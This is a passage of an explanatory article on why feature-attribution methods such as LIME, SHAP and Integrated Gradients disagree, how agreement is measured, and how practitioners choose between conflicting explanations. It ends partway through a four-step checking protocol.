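# Resolving conflicting feature attributions: practitioner judgment, aggregation and consensus training

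## Why attribution methods conflict and how the conflict is measured

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For example, a bank's credit model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a probability of repayment. If the model is a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, nobody can tell from its parameters why this applicant got this probability. An attribution method takes the trained model $f$ and the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a vector $\phi$ of $d$ scores, one per feature. A positive $\phi_i$ means that feature $i$ raised the output, and a negative $\phi_i$ means that it lowered the output.

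Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods often give different lists of influential features for the same model's prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the problem its name. The disagreement matters most when someone acts on the list. For example, an applicant who hopes to qualify next year needs to know which fact to change.

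### How six common methods compute their scores

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's outputs for altered inputs. The other four need the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, so they do not work on decision trees.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

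$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy $z$ moves away from $x$ and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The average of those changes is the feature's Shapley value:

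$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. A model cannot run with features missing, so SHAP replaces them with values from a background sample of other rows. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so most implementations, including KernelSHAP, use only a sample of subsets.

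The plain gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the simplest of the remaining four. It measures how fast the output would move if feature $i$ changed by a tiny amount. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over many noisy copies of the input, because raw gradients can jump about between neighbouring points. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline (often all zeros), and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to $x$:

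$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Its scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the model's output at the baseline.

These formulas can give different scores even for a linear model with output $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give feature $i$ the score $w_i$, Gradient×Input gives it $w_ix_i$, and Integrated Gradients gives it $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. If feature $i$ is debt and an applicant has none, the plain gradient scores it $w_i$ and Gradient×Input scores it zero, even though both are computed correctly.

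### One loan, three attributions

Suppose a bank's model scores one loan application from four features, and three attribution methods return the invented numbers below. Positive numbers push towards approval.

| Feature | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Debt | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Late payments | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| Account age | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.05 |

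Debt is the main reason against approval under A and B, but late payments are the main reason under C. Under B, the applicant's late payments even count in favour of the loan.

Most loan officers would reject B because of that last point. Whether they should depends on the distinction, used throughout the literature, between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces a person. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, ask for both in high-stakes use. B is implausible, but the table doesn't show whether it is unfaithful. If the bank's past customers with a few late payments happened to repay well, the model may have learned to reward late payments. In that case B would be faithful, and C, which matches the usual idea of credit risk, would be wrong about this model.

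Attribution methods conflict partly because they measure different quantities, such as a local slope or an average over subsets of features. Results can also differ because of the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$. At the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) but gives all of it to the second feature from a baseline of (1, 0). They regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison. Jukić and colleagues argue instead that one trained model can have only one importance ranking for its decision, so when methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. That inference holds only if the methods estimate the same quantity, and the two baselines in the multiplication example define different quantities.

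The third source of conflict is sampling noise, which can make two runs of the same method disagree. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP five times on the same trained models and inputs, drawing 100 new background rows each time. With a transformer network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. With the same kind of network on the much smaller German Credit dataset, the top feature stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. LIME also varies between runs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting numerical features into five or more bins changed LIME's attributions no more than rerunning LIME on unchanged data did.

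More computation removes some of this noise but does not resolve the rest of the conflict. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) includes a check on a model simple enough for its exact overall feature importances to be known. The Kendall correlation between KernelSHAP's ranking and the exact one rose from 0.72 at 25 samples to 0.87 at 500, while LIME's stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. The check concerns importances over the whole dataset, so it does not directly apply to single predictions, but it suggests that longer runs alone will not bring LIME and SHAP into agreement.

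### The six agreement metrics

An agreement metric scores how similar two attributions are. Krishna and colleagues based six such metrics on interviews with 25 data scientists, who cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and mostly ignored the raw values. For each metric, a higher score means more agreement.

Four of the metrics look only at the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores when the sign is ignored:

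- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that also hold the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures work on any set of features the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings. For $n$ features with no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum \delta_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

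On the loan, A's top two are income and debt, in that order, and B's are debt and income. So their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0. For the rank correlation, A ranks the four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and B ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Every feature is off by one place, the squared differences sum to 4, and the coefficient is $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. The full set of results looks like this:

| Metric | A and B | A and C | B and C |
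|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, all four | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all four | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A is closest to B by feature agreement but to C by rank agreement. The result changes again when the comparison covers all four features. A and C have the same sign on every feature (sign agreement 1), while A and B have opposite signs on late payments (0.75). Anyone who wants to report that two methods "mostly agree" can usually find a metric that supports the claim. Some studies also discard information before comparing attributions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, first takes absolute values, after which B's +0.10 for late payments would look much like A's −0.15.

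A feature agreement score is also nearly meaningless without k and d, because chance alone produces a good deal of agreement. Two methods that each picked their top k features at random out of d would share a fraction k/d of them on average. For the top 2 of 4 features, that is 0.5, the same value as for A and C. When k equals d, the score is always 1.

### Rank correlation or linear correlation

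Before Krishna and colleagues, studies of language models had mostly measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Jukić and colleagues argue against it with a toy example in which a model judges the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" to be positive. One method scores the seven words 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 1.00, and the other scores them 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.80. A reader would take these for the same explanation, since both attribute the prediction almost entirely to "great". Yet Kendall's tau is −0.43, because the 15 pairs among the six unimportant words are all reversed and only the 6 pairs that include "great" keep the same order, which gives (6 − 15)/21. Pearson's r, which measures how close the relationship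 between the two sets of scores is to a straight line, is 0.99.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared two sampling procedures that both estimate the same Shapley values. Their rankings often matched perfectly for the most important features but frequently differed for less important ones, so a rank correlation over all features will show some disagreement even between methods that estimate the same values.

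Pearson's r also has a weakness, which the toy sentence shows: without the word "great", r falls from 0.99 to −1. The high value depended on one dominant score, so it is no help to a user who cares about the second or third most important feature. On real text classifiers, Jukić and colleagues consistently found higher values with Pearson's r than with Kendall's tau, and they interpreted the gap as a sign that tau had penalized trivial differences. But higher values are weak evidence that r is the better metric. Switching to r does not remove the conflict either. On movie reviews, with a recurrent network, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that passes contributions backwards through the network's layers) had a tau of 0.28 and an r of 0.60. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, the figures were 0.13 and 0.27.

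Hwang and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which a metric on raw values hid changes that a reader would notice. They compared reruns of SHAP by the straight-line distance between the two score vectors and by the overlap of the top three features, and counted how often each exceeded a reference level computed from randomly generated attributions or rankings. The share rounded to 0% on every dataset for distance, but reached 49% on Give Me Some Credit for top-three overlap. In the loan example, method B scores income at 0.25 and account age at 0.20. If a rerun lowered income by 0.03 and raised account age by 0.03, the distance between the runs would be a negligible 0.04, but account age would replace income in the top two.

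The two findings are compatible because rank correlation understates agreement when features at the bottom of the list are nearly tied, while distances between raw values overstate it when the near-ties are at the top. Loan officers and applicants generally see a short ranked list, so top-k metrics are the natural first choice for them. Reporting a correlation as well helps catch cases where the top-k cutoff falls between two almost equal scores.

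### How large the disagreement is

Krishna and colleagues applied the six methods to four datasets. To limit sampling noise, they raised the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. For KernelSHAP on the COMPAS dataset, which has only seven features, they used all 128 subsets of features to compute exact Shapley values. The conflict they measured therefore comes mostly from differences between the methods.

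COMPAS covers 4,937 criminal defendants, and the model predicts a risk score for each. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in closer to opposite orders than the same order. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. This may be because, as in the linear model above, methods in the first pair report a slope, while those in the second multiply a slope by the feature's value or by its distance from a baseline. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has twenty features for 1,000 loan applicants, than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because more features can be ordered in more ways. On both datasets,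 disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression.

The methods disagreed more on text. For a network that sorts AG News sentences by topic, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure over 11 positions, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down a place and can reduce the score to zero. But feature agreement, which is less strict, was still only 0.61 for the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, one of the better pairs.

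On images, agreement between methods depended almost entirely on whether a feature was a region or a single pixel. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions when explaining the image classifier ResNet-18, and had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Studies from 2026 find much the same, including one close to the running example. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a default predictor on 32,581 loan applications and compared SHAP with LIME. The two methods shared 8 of their top 10 features but agreed much less on the order of those eight, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43 and a Spearman correlation of 0.52, neither statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. Only one feature appeared in both top threes, and LIME's top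 feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The overlap of eight is also less impressive than it sounds, because two random selections of ten from the model's 17 features would share almost six on average. The rankings are averaged over applicants (100 for SHAP, 50 for LIME), so they do not show how far the methods differ for any one person.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared the top five features under SHAP and LIME for each of the 20 combinations of five models and four patient classes. The two methods shared between one and four of their top five features. Random picks from the 12 available features would share about two on average, so in the worst cases SHAP and LIME agreed less than expected by chance.

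The lowest figures come from genomics, where each position in a DNA sequence is a feature. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five methods on three large models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. Mean Spearman correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. For the 20 most important positions, they used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. The best pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, reached 0.494. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean agreement on fewer than half of the important positions, but Jaccard values run lower than feature agreement, and 0.494 corresponds to roughly 13 shared positions out of 20. The rank correlations are stronger evidence for their case, although they cover every position, including the unimportant ones that worried Jukić and colleagues.

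Attribution methods sometimes agree strongly. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of models that infer gaze direction from electrical signals around the eye, compared SHAP and LIME rankings of the same 31 features and found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because it set LIME's explanations of selected samples against SHAP's overall ranking. Still, agreement was lower for the simpler model, the single tree, which does not fit the suggestion by Krishna and colleagues that disagreement may grow with model complexity. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* found that agreement depended more on the prediction task than on the type of neural network, and was high among most methods when the task was to predict a number. How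 well SHAP and LIME agree on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well they will agree on another, so anyone who relies on attributions has to measure the agreement on their own model.

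## What data scientists do when explanations conflict

Most data scientists who get conflicting attributions seem either to pick one by a personal rule of thumb or to have no way of choosing. The main evidence comes from two small studies by Krishna and colleagues. One was the set of interviews behind their six agreement metrics, and the other was an online study in which participants chose between two explanations of the same prediction. Other researchers have tested how critically people read a single explanation, which probably affects how well they choose between two.

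### The interviews

The 25 interviewees worked for three US companies in technology and finance, and all used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. In the half-hour interviews, 22 (88%) said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen the results disagree.

Most interviewees had more than one criterion for a disagreement. Twenty-one (84%) considered the set of top features, typically the top five to ten, the most critical information in an explanation, so they counted two different sets as a disagreement. Nineteen (76%) counted a different sign on a top feature, and 18 (72%) counted a different order among the top features. Sixteen (64%) checked the order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Almost all ignored the raw values, because 24 (96%) thought that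 scores from different methods were not comparable. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP divides up a predicted probability.

By these criteria, every pair of methods in the loan example conflicts, because no two have the same top two features in the same order.

The 84% is not an estimate of how many data scientists in general encounter disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues recruited by emailing the companies' explainable machine learning groups. Members of those groups are unusually likely to run several methods, and only people who run more than one, such as both SHAP and LIME, can see them disagree.

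### The online study

According to the 2024 journal version, the online study also had 25 participants, of whom 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also given interviews, although Krishna and colleagues' introduction calls the online participants another set of data scientists. These were presumably the 12 from industry, since all the interviewees worked for companies. The two studies therefore cover 38 people, not 50, and about half of the online participants had already discussed disagreement with the researchers.

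Participants first read a page about the COMPAS neural network, its seven features and the six attribution methods, with links to the original papers. The study had 15 prompts, one for each pair of methods, and each participant worked through five. A prompt showed two methods' scores for the same defendant as bar charts, and participants were to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk. They rated the agreement between the two charts on a four-step scale. Those who saw less than complete agreement then chose which explanation they would rely on, or "it depends", and gave a reason.

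Krishna and colleagues give incompatible accounts of how they chose defendants. In the main text, they write that they selected cases with high disagreement. In the appendix, they write that for each pair they took the defendant who maximised the rank correlation between the two explanations, which would be the case where the methods agreed most. "Maximised" may be a slip for "minimised". The participants' ratings do not settle which account is right: 18% of answers were "completely disagree", 50% "mostly disagree", 28% "mostly agree" and 4% "completely agree". In either case, they hand-picked the defendants, so the 68% of answers reporting disagreement does not show how often attributions conflict in general. That figure is probably too high if the main text is right and too low if the appendix is.

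When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it and Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. The other 62% of answers were split between the two methods shown, so an average method would have been chosen about 31% of the time. If everyone completed five prompts and the pairs came up equally often, each method appeared about 42 times. With that many answers, the gap between KernelSHAP and Gradient×Input is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though each person gave several answers.

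The results for individual pairs of methods are much weaker. Each pair received about eight answers on average, and Krishna and colleagues dropped the pairs with four or fewer. They report, for example, that half of the industry participants preferred LIME to Integrated Gradients while the academics chose neither, but each group probably had only about four people.

Participants gave three main kinds of reason for their choices:

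| Reason | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a newer paper | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

The three numbers in the last row are inconsistent. The two groups were about the same size, so 7.5% and 26% should give an overall figure of about 17%. At least one of the numbers is probably wrong, although data type would still be the least common of the three reasons at 17%.

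The reasons also differed by method. For Integrated Gradients, 86% of the reasons were that its paper was better. Data type was the most common reason for choosing LIME (54%) and KernelSHAP (36%), and greater familiarity made up another 25% of the reasons for KernelSHAP. SmoothGrad was the only method for which most of the reasons (58%) concerned the chart itself.

Theory, recency and data type account for 56% of the reasons participants gave, and none of these requires looking at the scores. The prompts named the methods, so KernelSHAP's 66.7% may reflect its reputation as much as the explanations it produced. Hiding the names would have separated the two. Krishna and colleagues also did not establish which explanation in each pair was more faithful, so their results don't show whether participants chose well.

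### The 86% figure

In the study's best-known result, 14 of 19 participants said in a closing questionnaire that they encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. Of the five who answered no, three had not really paid attention to the issue. The study had six other participants, of whom five had never used explanation methods and one declined to answer because they were not a practitioner.

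Krishna and colleagues sorted 14 people's answers about how they resolve disagreements between explanations into three groups. Seven people (50%) used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, the newest one or the one with the best-documented software. Five (36%) had no way to resolve disagreements, and several of them hoped that researchers would provide one. The other two (14%) proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

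The 86% combines the first two groups, 12 people out of 14. Krishna and colleagues call it 86% of the online study's participants, but the study had 25 participants, and 12 is 48% of them. The figure also groups people with very different habits. One of the seven used "rules of thumb based on results in papers", which is at least an attempt to use evidence, while the five had no basis for deciding.

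The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 14 is about 60% to 96%, and that assumes the practitioners were a random sample. The study is good evidence that ad hoc choices are common among people with a special interest in explanations, but it is too small to show whether the true share is two thirds or nine tenths. Data scientists with less interest in the subject are unlikely to have better methods.

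### Popularity, recency and good documentation

When many people use a software package, someone is more likely to have found its bugs, and good documentation makes misuse less likely. The SHAP package's popularity is therefore a reason to believe that it computes Shapley values correctly. Its popularity does not show that Shapley values are the right quantity for the question, or that 100 background rows are enough for the model.

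Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to plot each feature's effect directly, and five used SHAP on an ensemble of decision trees. Several trusted their tool because it was public and widely used. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but assumed that the popular tool was showing them for a reason.

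The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion about this. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Each participant saw only one tool, so the study did not test how people choose between conflicting explanations. It does show that data scientists sometimes trust a popular tool instead of checking what it has found.

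Recency is a good reason to prefer a method when it fixes a known defect of an older one, as SmoothGrad does by reducing the noise in plain gradients. But recency cannot settle most of the conflicts in the online study, because the original papers on SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all appeared in 2017, and LIME's appeared only a year earlier.

### Axioms and theory

One participant in the online study considered Integrated Gradients more rigorous than SmoothGrad partly because of its axioms, the formal conditions that the method provably satisfies. One of these axioms, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. The plain gradient can violate this. Suppose a bank's model raises an applicant's score steadily with income up to $50,000, by 0.5 in total, and ignores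 any income above that. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the plain gradient gives income an attribution of zero, because a slightly higher income would not change the applicant's score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero income gives income the full 0.5.

The axiom is a good reason to prefer Integrated Gradients if the applicant asks why the model approved the loan. But if the applicant asks whether a small raise would improve the score further, zero is the correct answer and 0.5 would be misleading. An axiom therefore supports a method only to the extent that the user's question requires the property the axiom describes.

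Shapley values have a stronger theoretical basis, since they are the only way to divide a payoff that satisfies a set of fairness axioms. But the axioms apply only once the payoffs $v(S)$ are fixed, and a different background sample changes the payoffs and scores without breaking any axiom. The axioms are also not guaranteed to hold for the sampled estimates that most users get. Theory can rule out a method with a relevant defect, but two methods that satisfy equally good axioms can still conflict.

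### Data type

The preference for LIME and SHAP on tabular data has a sound technical basis. Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, and of the six methods only LIME and SHAP work on those. Tables also often contain categorical features, such as a defendant's sex and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor in COMPAS. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which is impossible for a feature coded 0 or 1. LIME and SHAP replace feature values with other values, which usually makes more sense for categories. This is less of a problem for Integrated Gradients, which can cover the whole step from 0 to 1 if the baseline has the other value.

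The online study used a neural network, so all six methods could be applied. Three of the model's seven features (age, number of prior crimes and length of stay in jail) were numeric. Participants who gave data type as their only reason were applying a rule of thumb that fits tree ensembles much better.

Practitioners also cannot use data type to choose between LIME and SHAP, and conflicts between these two are probably the ones they meet most often. Of the 19 participants who described their daily work to Krishna and colleagues, 16 used explanations on tabular data, 14 used LIME and 14 used SHAP. Nine said they preferred both LIME and SHAP, which does not help when the two conflict, as they did in Pratama and Tseng's study of loan defaults.

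### Fit with intuition

Choosing the more intuitive explanation is the most dangerous of these habits, because people usually judge what is intuitive by what they know about the world, when an attribution describes the model. In the loan example, an officer who rejects explanation B because it counts late payments in the applicant's favour may be discarding the only explanation that reveals a fault in the model.

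Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, of which 90 follow common sense and 10 have learned something absurd. For each model, one explanation method is faithful and the other shows the opposite. An auditor who always picks the intuitive explanation will be right about the 90 sensible models but will miss all 10 faulty ones.

In the online study, one participant noted that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the underlying data. Other participants may well have rejected the same chart as implausible, and Gradient×Input was the method they chose least. If the network did rely mainly on age and race, they would have been rejecting the more useful explanation. But the chart may have been an artefact, since Gradient×Input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, such as the number of prior crimes for a first offender. Krishna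 and colleagues did not test which was the case. They also told participants to assume that the prediction was correct, which may have encouraged people to look for sensible reasons behind it.

People are also not very good at telling a reasonable explanation from a nonsensical one. In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues (2020) showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. On average, participants rated the rearranged explanations about as reasonable as the real ones. With almost 100 people per condition, the survey would probably have detected a medium-sized difference. One participant interpreted the rearranged SHAP charts as describing a married, college-educated person with a full-time job, and concluded that the high predicted income made sense.

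The rearranged charts made participants less confident in the model. Losing confidence is the right response to a strange result if the explanation is faithful, but here the explanation was wrong. Participants who saw the rearranged charts still rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all conditions, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment. Most of those who gave high ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects and paid little attention to the explanations.

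Intuition is still useful for finding mistakes in the explanation code. If every feature has the opposite sign from what an expert expects, someone may have mixed up the two classes. Analysts can also rely more on intuition when they have independent knowledge of the model, such as knowing that it never receives the top-ranked feature. In other cases, a surprising explanation is a reason to test the model. The loan officer could rerun the application with no late payments and see whether the predicted probability of repayment goes up or down. If it goes down, B has the right sign for that change, even though the sign is counterintuitive.

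### Settling for a plausible answer

Even practitioners who know they should compare explanations may not make the effort. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 119 machine learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Some had only the usual data science tools, while others also had static charts from SHAP or a GAM, or an interactive explanation tool. Participants with static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without explanations, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

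Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. They illustrate it with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Asked what would turn a predicted survivor aged 37 into a predicted victim, a practitioner might raise the age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. That is plausible but wrong for this passenger, who was travelling first class. Neither interactive tools nor experience with machine learning made the answers more accurate.

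The experiment did not include conflicting explanations, but its results suggest that careful comparison is unlikely. A person who stops at the first plausible answer may never run a second method, or may run one and keep whichever result makes sense first. However, seeing two explanations contradict each other might prompt doubt and make people more careful. In an exploratory analysis, Kaur and colleagues (2024) found that less confident and more sceptical participants tended to give more accurate answers.

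Some people never see the conflict because they look only at a summary of the whole model. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how common explanation tools produce makeshift global rankings. The tools average the absolute value of each feature's score over every row of the training data, then rank the features by that average. Taking absolute values removes the sign, which 76% of the interviewees cared about. Suppose one method gives late payments +0.10 for half of the applicants and −0.10 for the other half, while another gives −0.10 for everyone. Both give late payments a global importance of 0.10, although they disagree on the sign for half of the applicants.

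### When the chooser has an interest in the result

A data scientist who picks by intuition may be trying to find the right explanation, but a bank that has to justify a rejection in the loan example could show the applicant whichever of the three lists is easiest to defend. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Why do explanations fail?* that someone acting in bad faith can use the conflict between methods in this way to rationalise unfair decisions. They also point out that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and can differ even when both are faithful, so the bank could do this without using a faulty method.

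Unlike intuition, the cruder rules let a bank choose a method before it sees any scores. It can commit to SHAP because SHAP is popular or because the data are tabular. The choice may be poor, but the bank cannot then adjust it for each applicant. A bank can judge whether an explanation fits its intuition only after seeing the results, so relying on intuition leaves the most room for picking a convenient answer.

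### Answers that did not pick a favourite

Only two of the 14 participants, those who proposed measuring faithfulness, would test the explanations against the model itself. They would still have to choose among the many faithfulness metrics that researchers have proposed. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such metrics on tabular data, notes that the number of options leaves users unsure how to proceed.

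Some participants in the online study who answered "it depends" did not know which method to trust or found neither explanation convincing. Others wanted to see the defendant's actual feature values, ask a domain expert or combine the two explanations. One participant, quoted by Krishna and colleagues, said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with some baseline individual or to understand how the model behaves on inputs very similar to the defendant's. Few other answers in the study raised the possibility that both explanations were correct.

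## Checking whether the methods answer the same question

When two conflicting methods measure different quantities, voting or averaging mixes the two, like averaging a car's speed with the distance it has travelled. It is therefore worth checking what each method measured before combining or choosing between them.

### Two correct answers that conflict

Suppose a simplified credit model multiplies income $x_1$, in tens of thousands of dollars, by account age $x_2$, in years, to give a score $f = x_1x_2$. The features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An applicant with an income of $80,000 and a two-year-old account scores 16 points.

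The gradient at this point is $(x_2, x_1) = (2, 8)$. Another $10,000 of income would add 2 points and another year would add 8, so account age ranks first.

A Shapley value needs a reference, which here is an applicant with a $40,000 income and a three-year-old account, who scores 12. Raising the income to $80,000 increases the score from 12 to 24, and then reducing the account age to two years lowers it to 16. In the opposite order, reducing the account age lowers the score from 12 to 8, and raising the income then increases it to 16. Income therefore contributes +12 or +8, which averages to +10, and account age contributes −8 or −4, which averages to −6. The two averages sum to 4, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

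The gradient and the Shapley values disagree on the top feature and on the sign of account age, yet both are correct. An older account would help this applicant, as the gradient indicates, and the account's current age is a disadvantage compared with the reference, as the Shapley values indicate. The average of the two attributions, 6 for income and 1 for account age, measures neither the effect of a change nor the difference from the reference. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded account age in months, the gradient for account age would fall from 8 to 0.67 and income would rank first, while the Shapley values would stay the same.

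### How much conflict comes from the choice of measure

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods for neural networks disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because some explanations are worse. They trained a network on 2,000 simulated rows in which the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, so they knew what each feature contributed. For $X_2$, whose effect is linear, the scores followed the formulas for a linear model. They were close to 1 in every test row under the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and about 2 on average under Gradient×Input and under Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The Integrated Gradients scores shifted down when the baseline was the average row.

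The shift can change a ranking. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, then for a row with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the two features 1 and 2. With the averages (0 and 2) as the baseline, it gives them 1 and 0, so $X_2$ goes from the more important feature to an irrelevant one.

For a feature with a linear effect, changing the baseline shifts the feature's score by the same amount for every person. Two methods with different baselines can therefore rank the same person's features differently, even though their scores for any one feature rise and fall together across people. Koenen and Wright found this pattern on COMPAS, where the methods often ranked the features differently for the same defendant, but their scores for each feature correlated strongly across defendants, except for the plain-gradient methods.

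This is good evidence that different references cause much of the conflict on COMPAS. The evidence is weaker for conflicts between LIME and SHAP on tree ensembles, because Koenen and Wright studied only methods designed for neural networks. But anyone with two conflicting methods can run the same comparison. If the two methods' scores for each feature correlate strongly across a few hundred applicants but their rankings for single applicants differ, the methods probably use different references or scales.

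### A four-step check

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a four-step protocol for investigating a disagreement. The first step is to check the model output and the features, the second is to check the value function and baseline, and the third is to measure approximation error. The fourth is to treat a conflict as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after those three checks.

Both attributions have to explain the same model output. A feature's score for the probability of repayment has the opposite sign to its score for the probability of default. Unless the user changes the settings, the SHAP package explains the log-odds of many boosted-tree classifiers, whereas LIME explains a predicted probability, so a user can compare different outputs without noticing.

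The features have to match too. If one method scores home ownership as a single feature and another scores "rents", "owns" and "has a mortgage" as separate columns, its importance may be split across three entries in one list. Adding the three scores makes the lists roughly comparable, although the total can differ from the SHAP value home ownership would get as a single feature. Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to state whether they normalised the scores or took absolute values.

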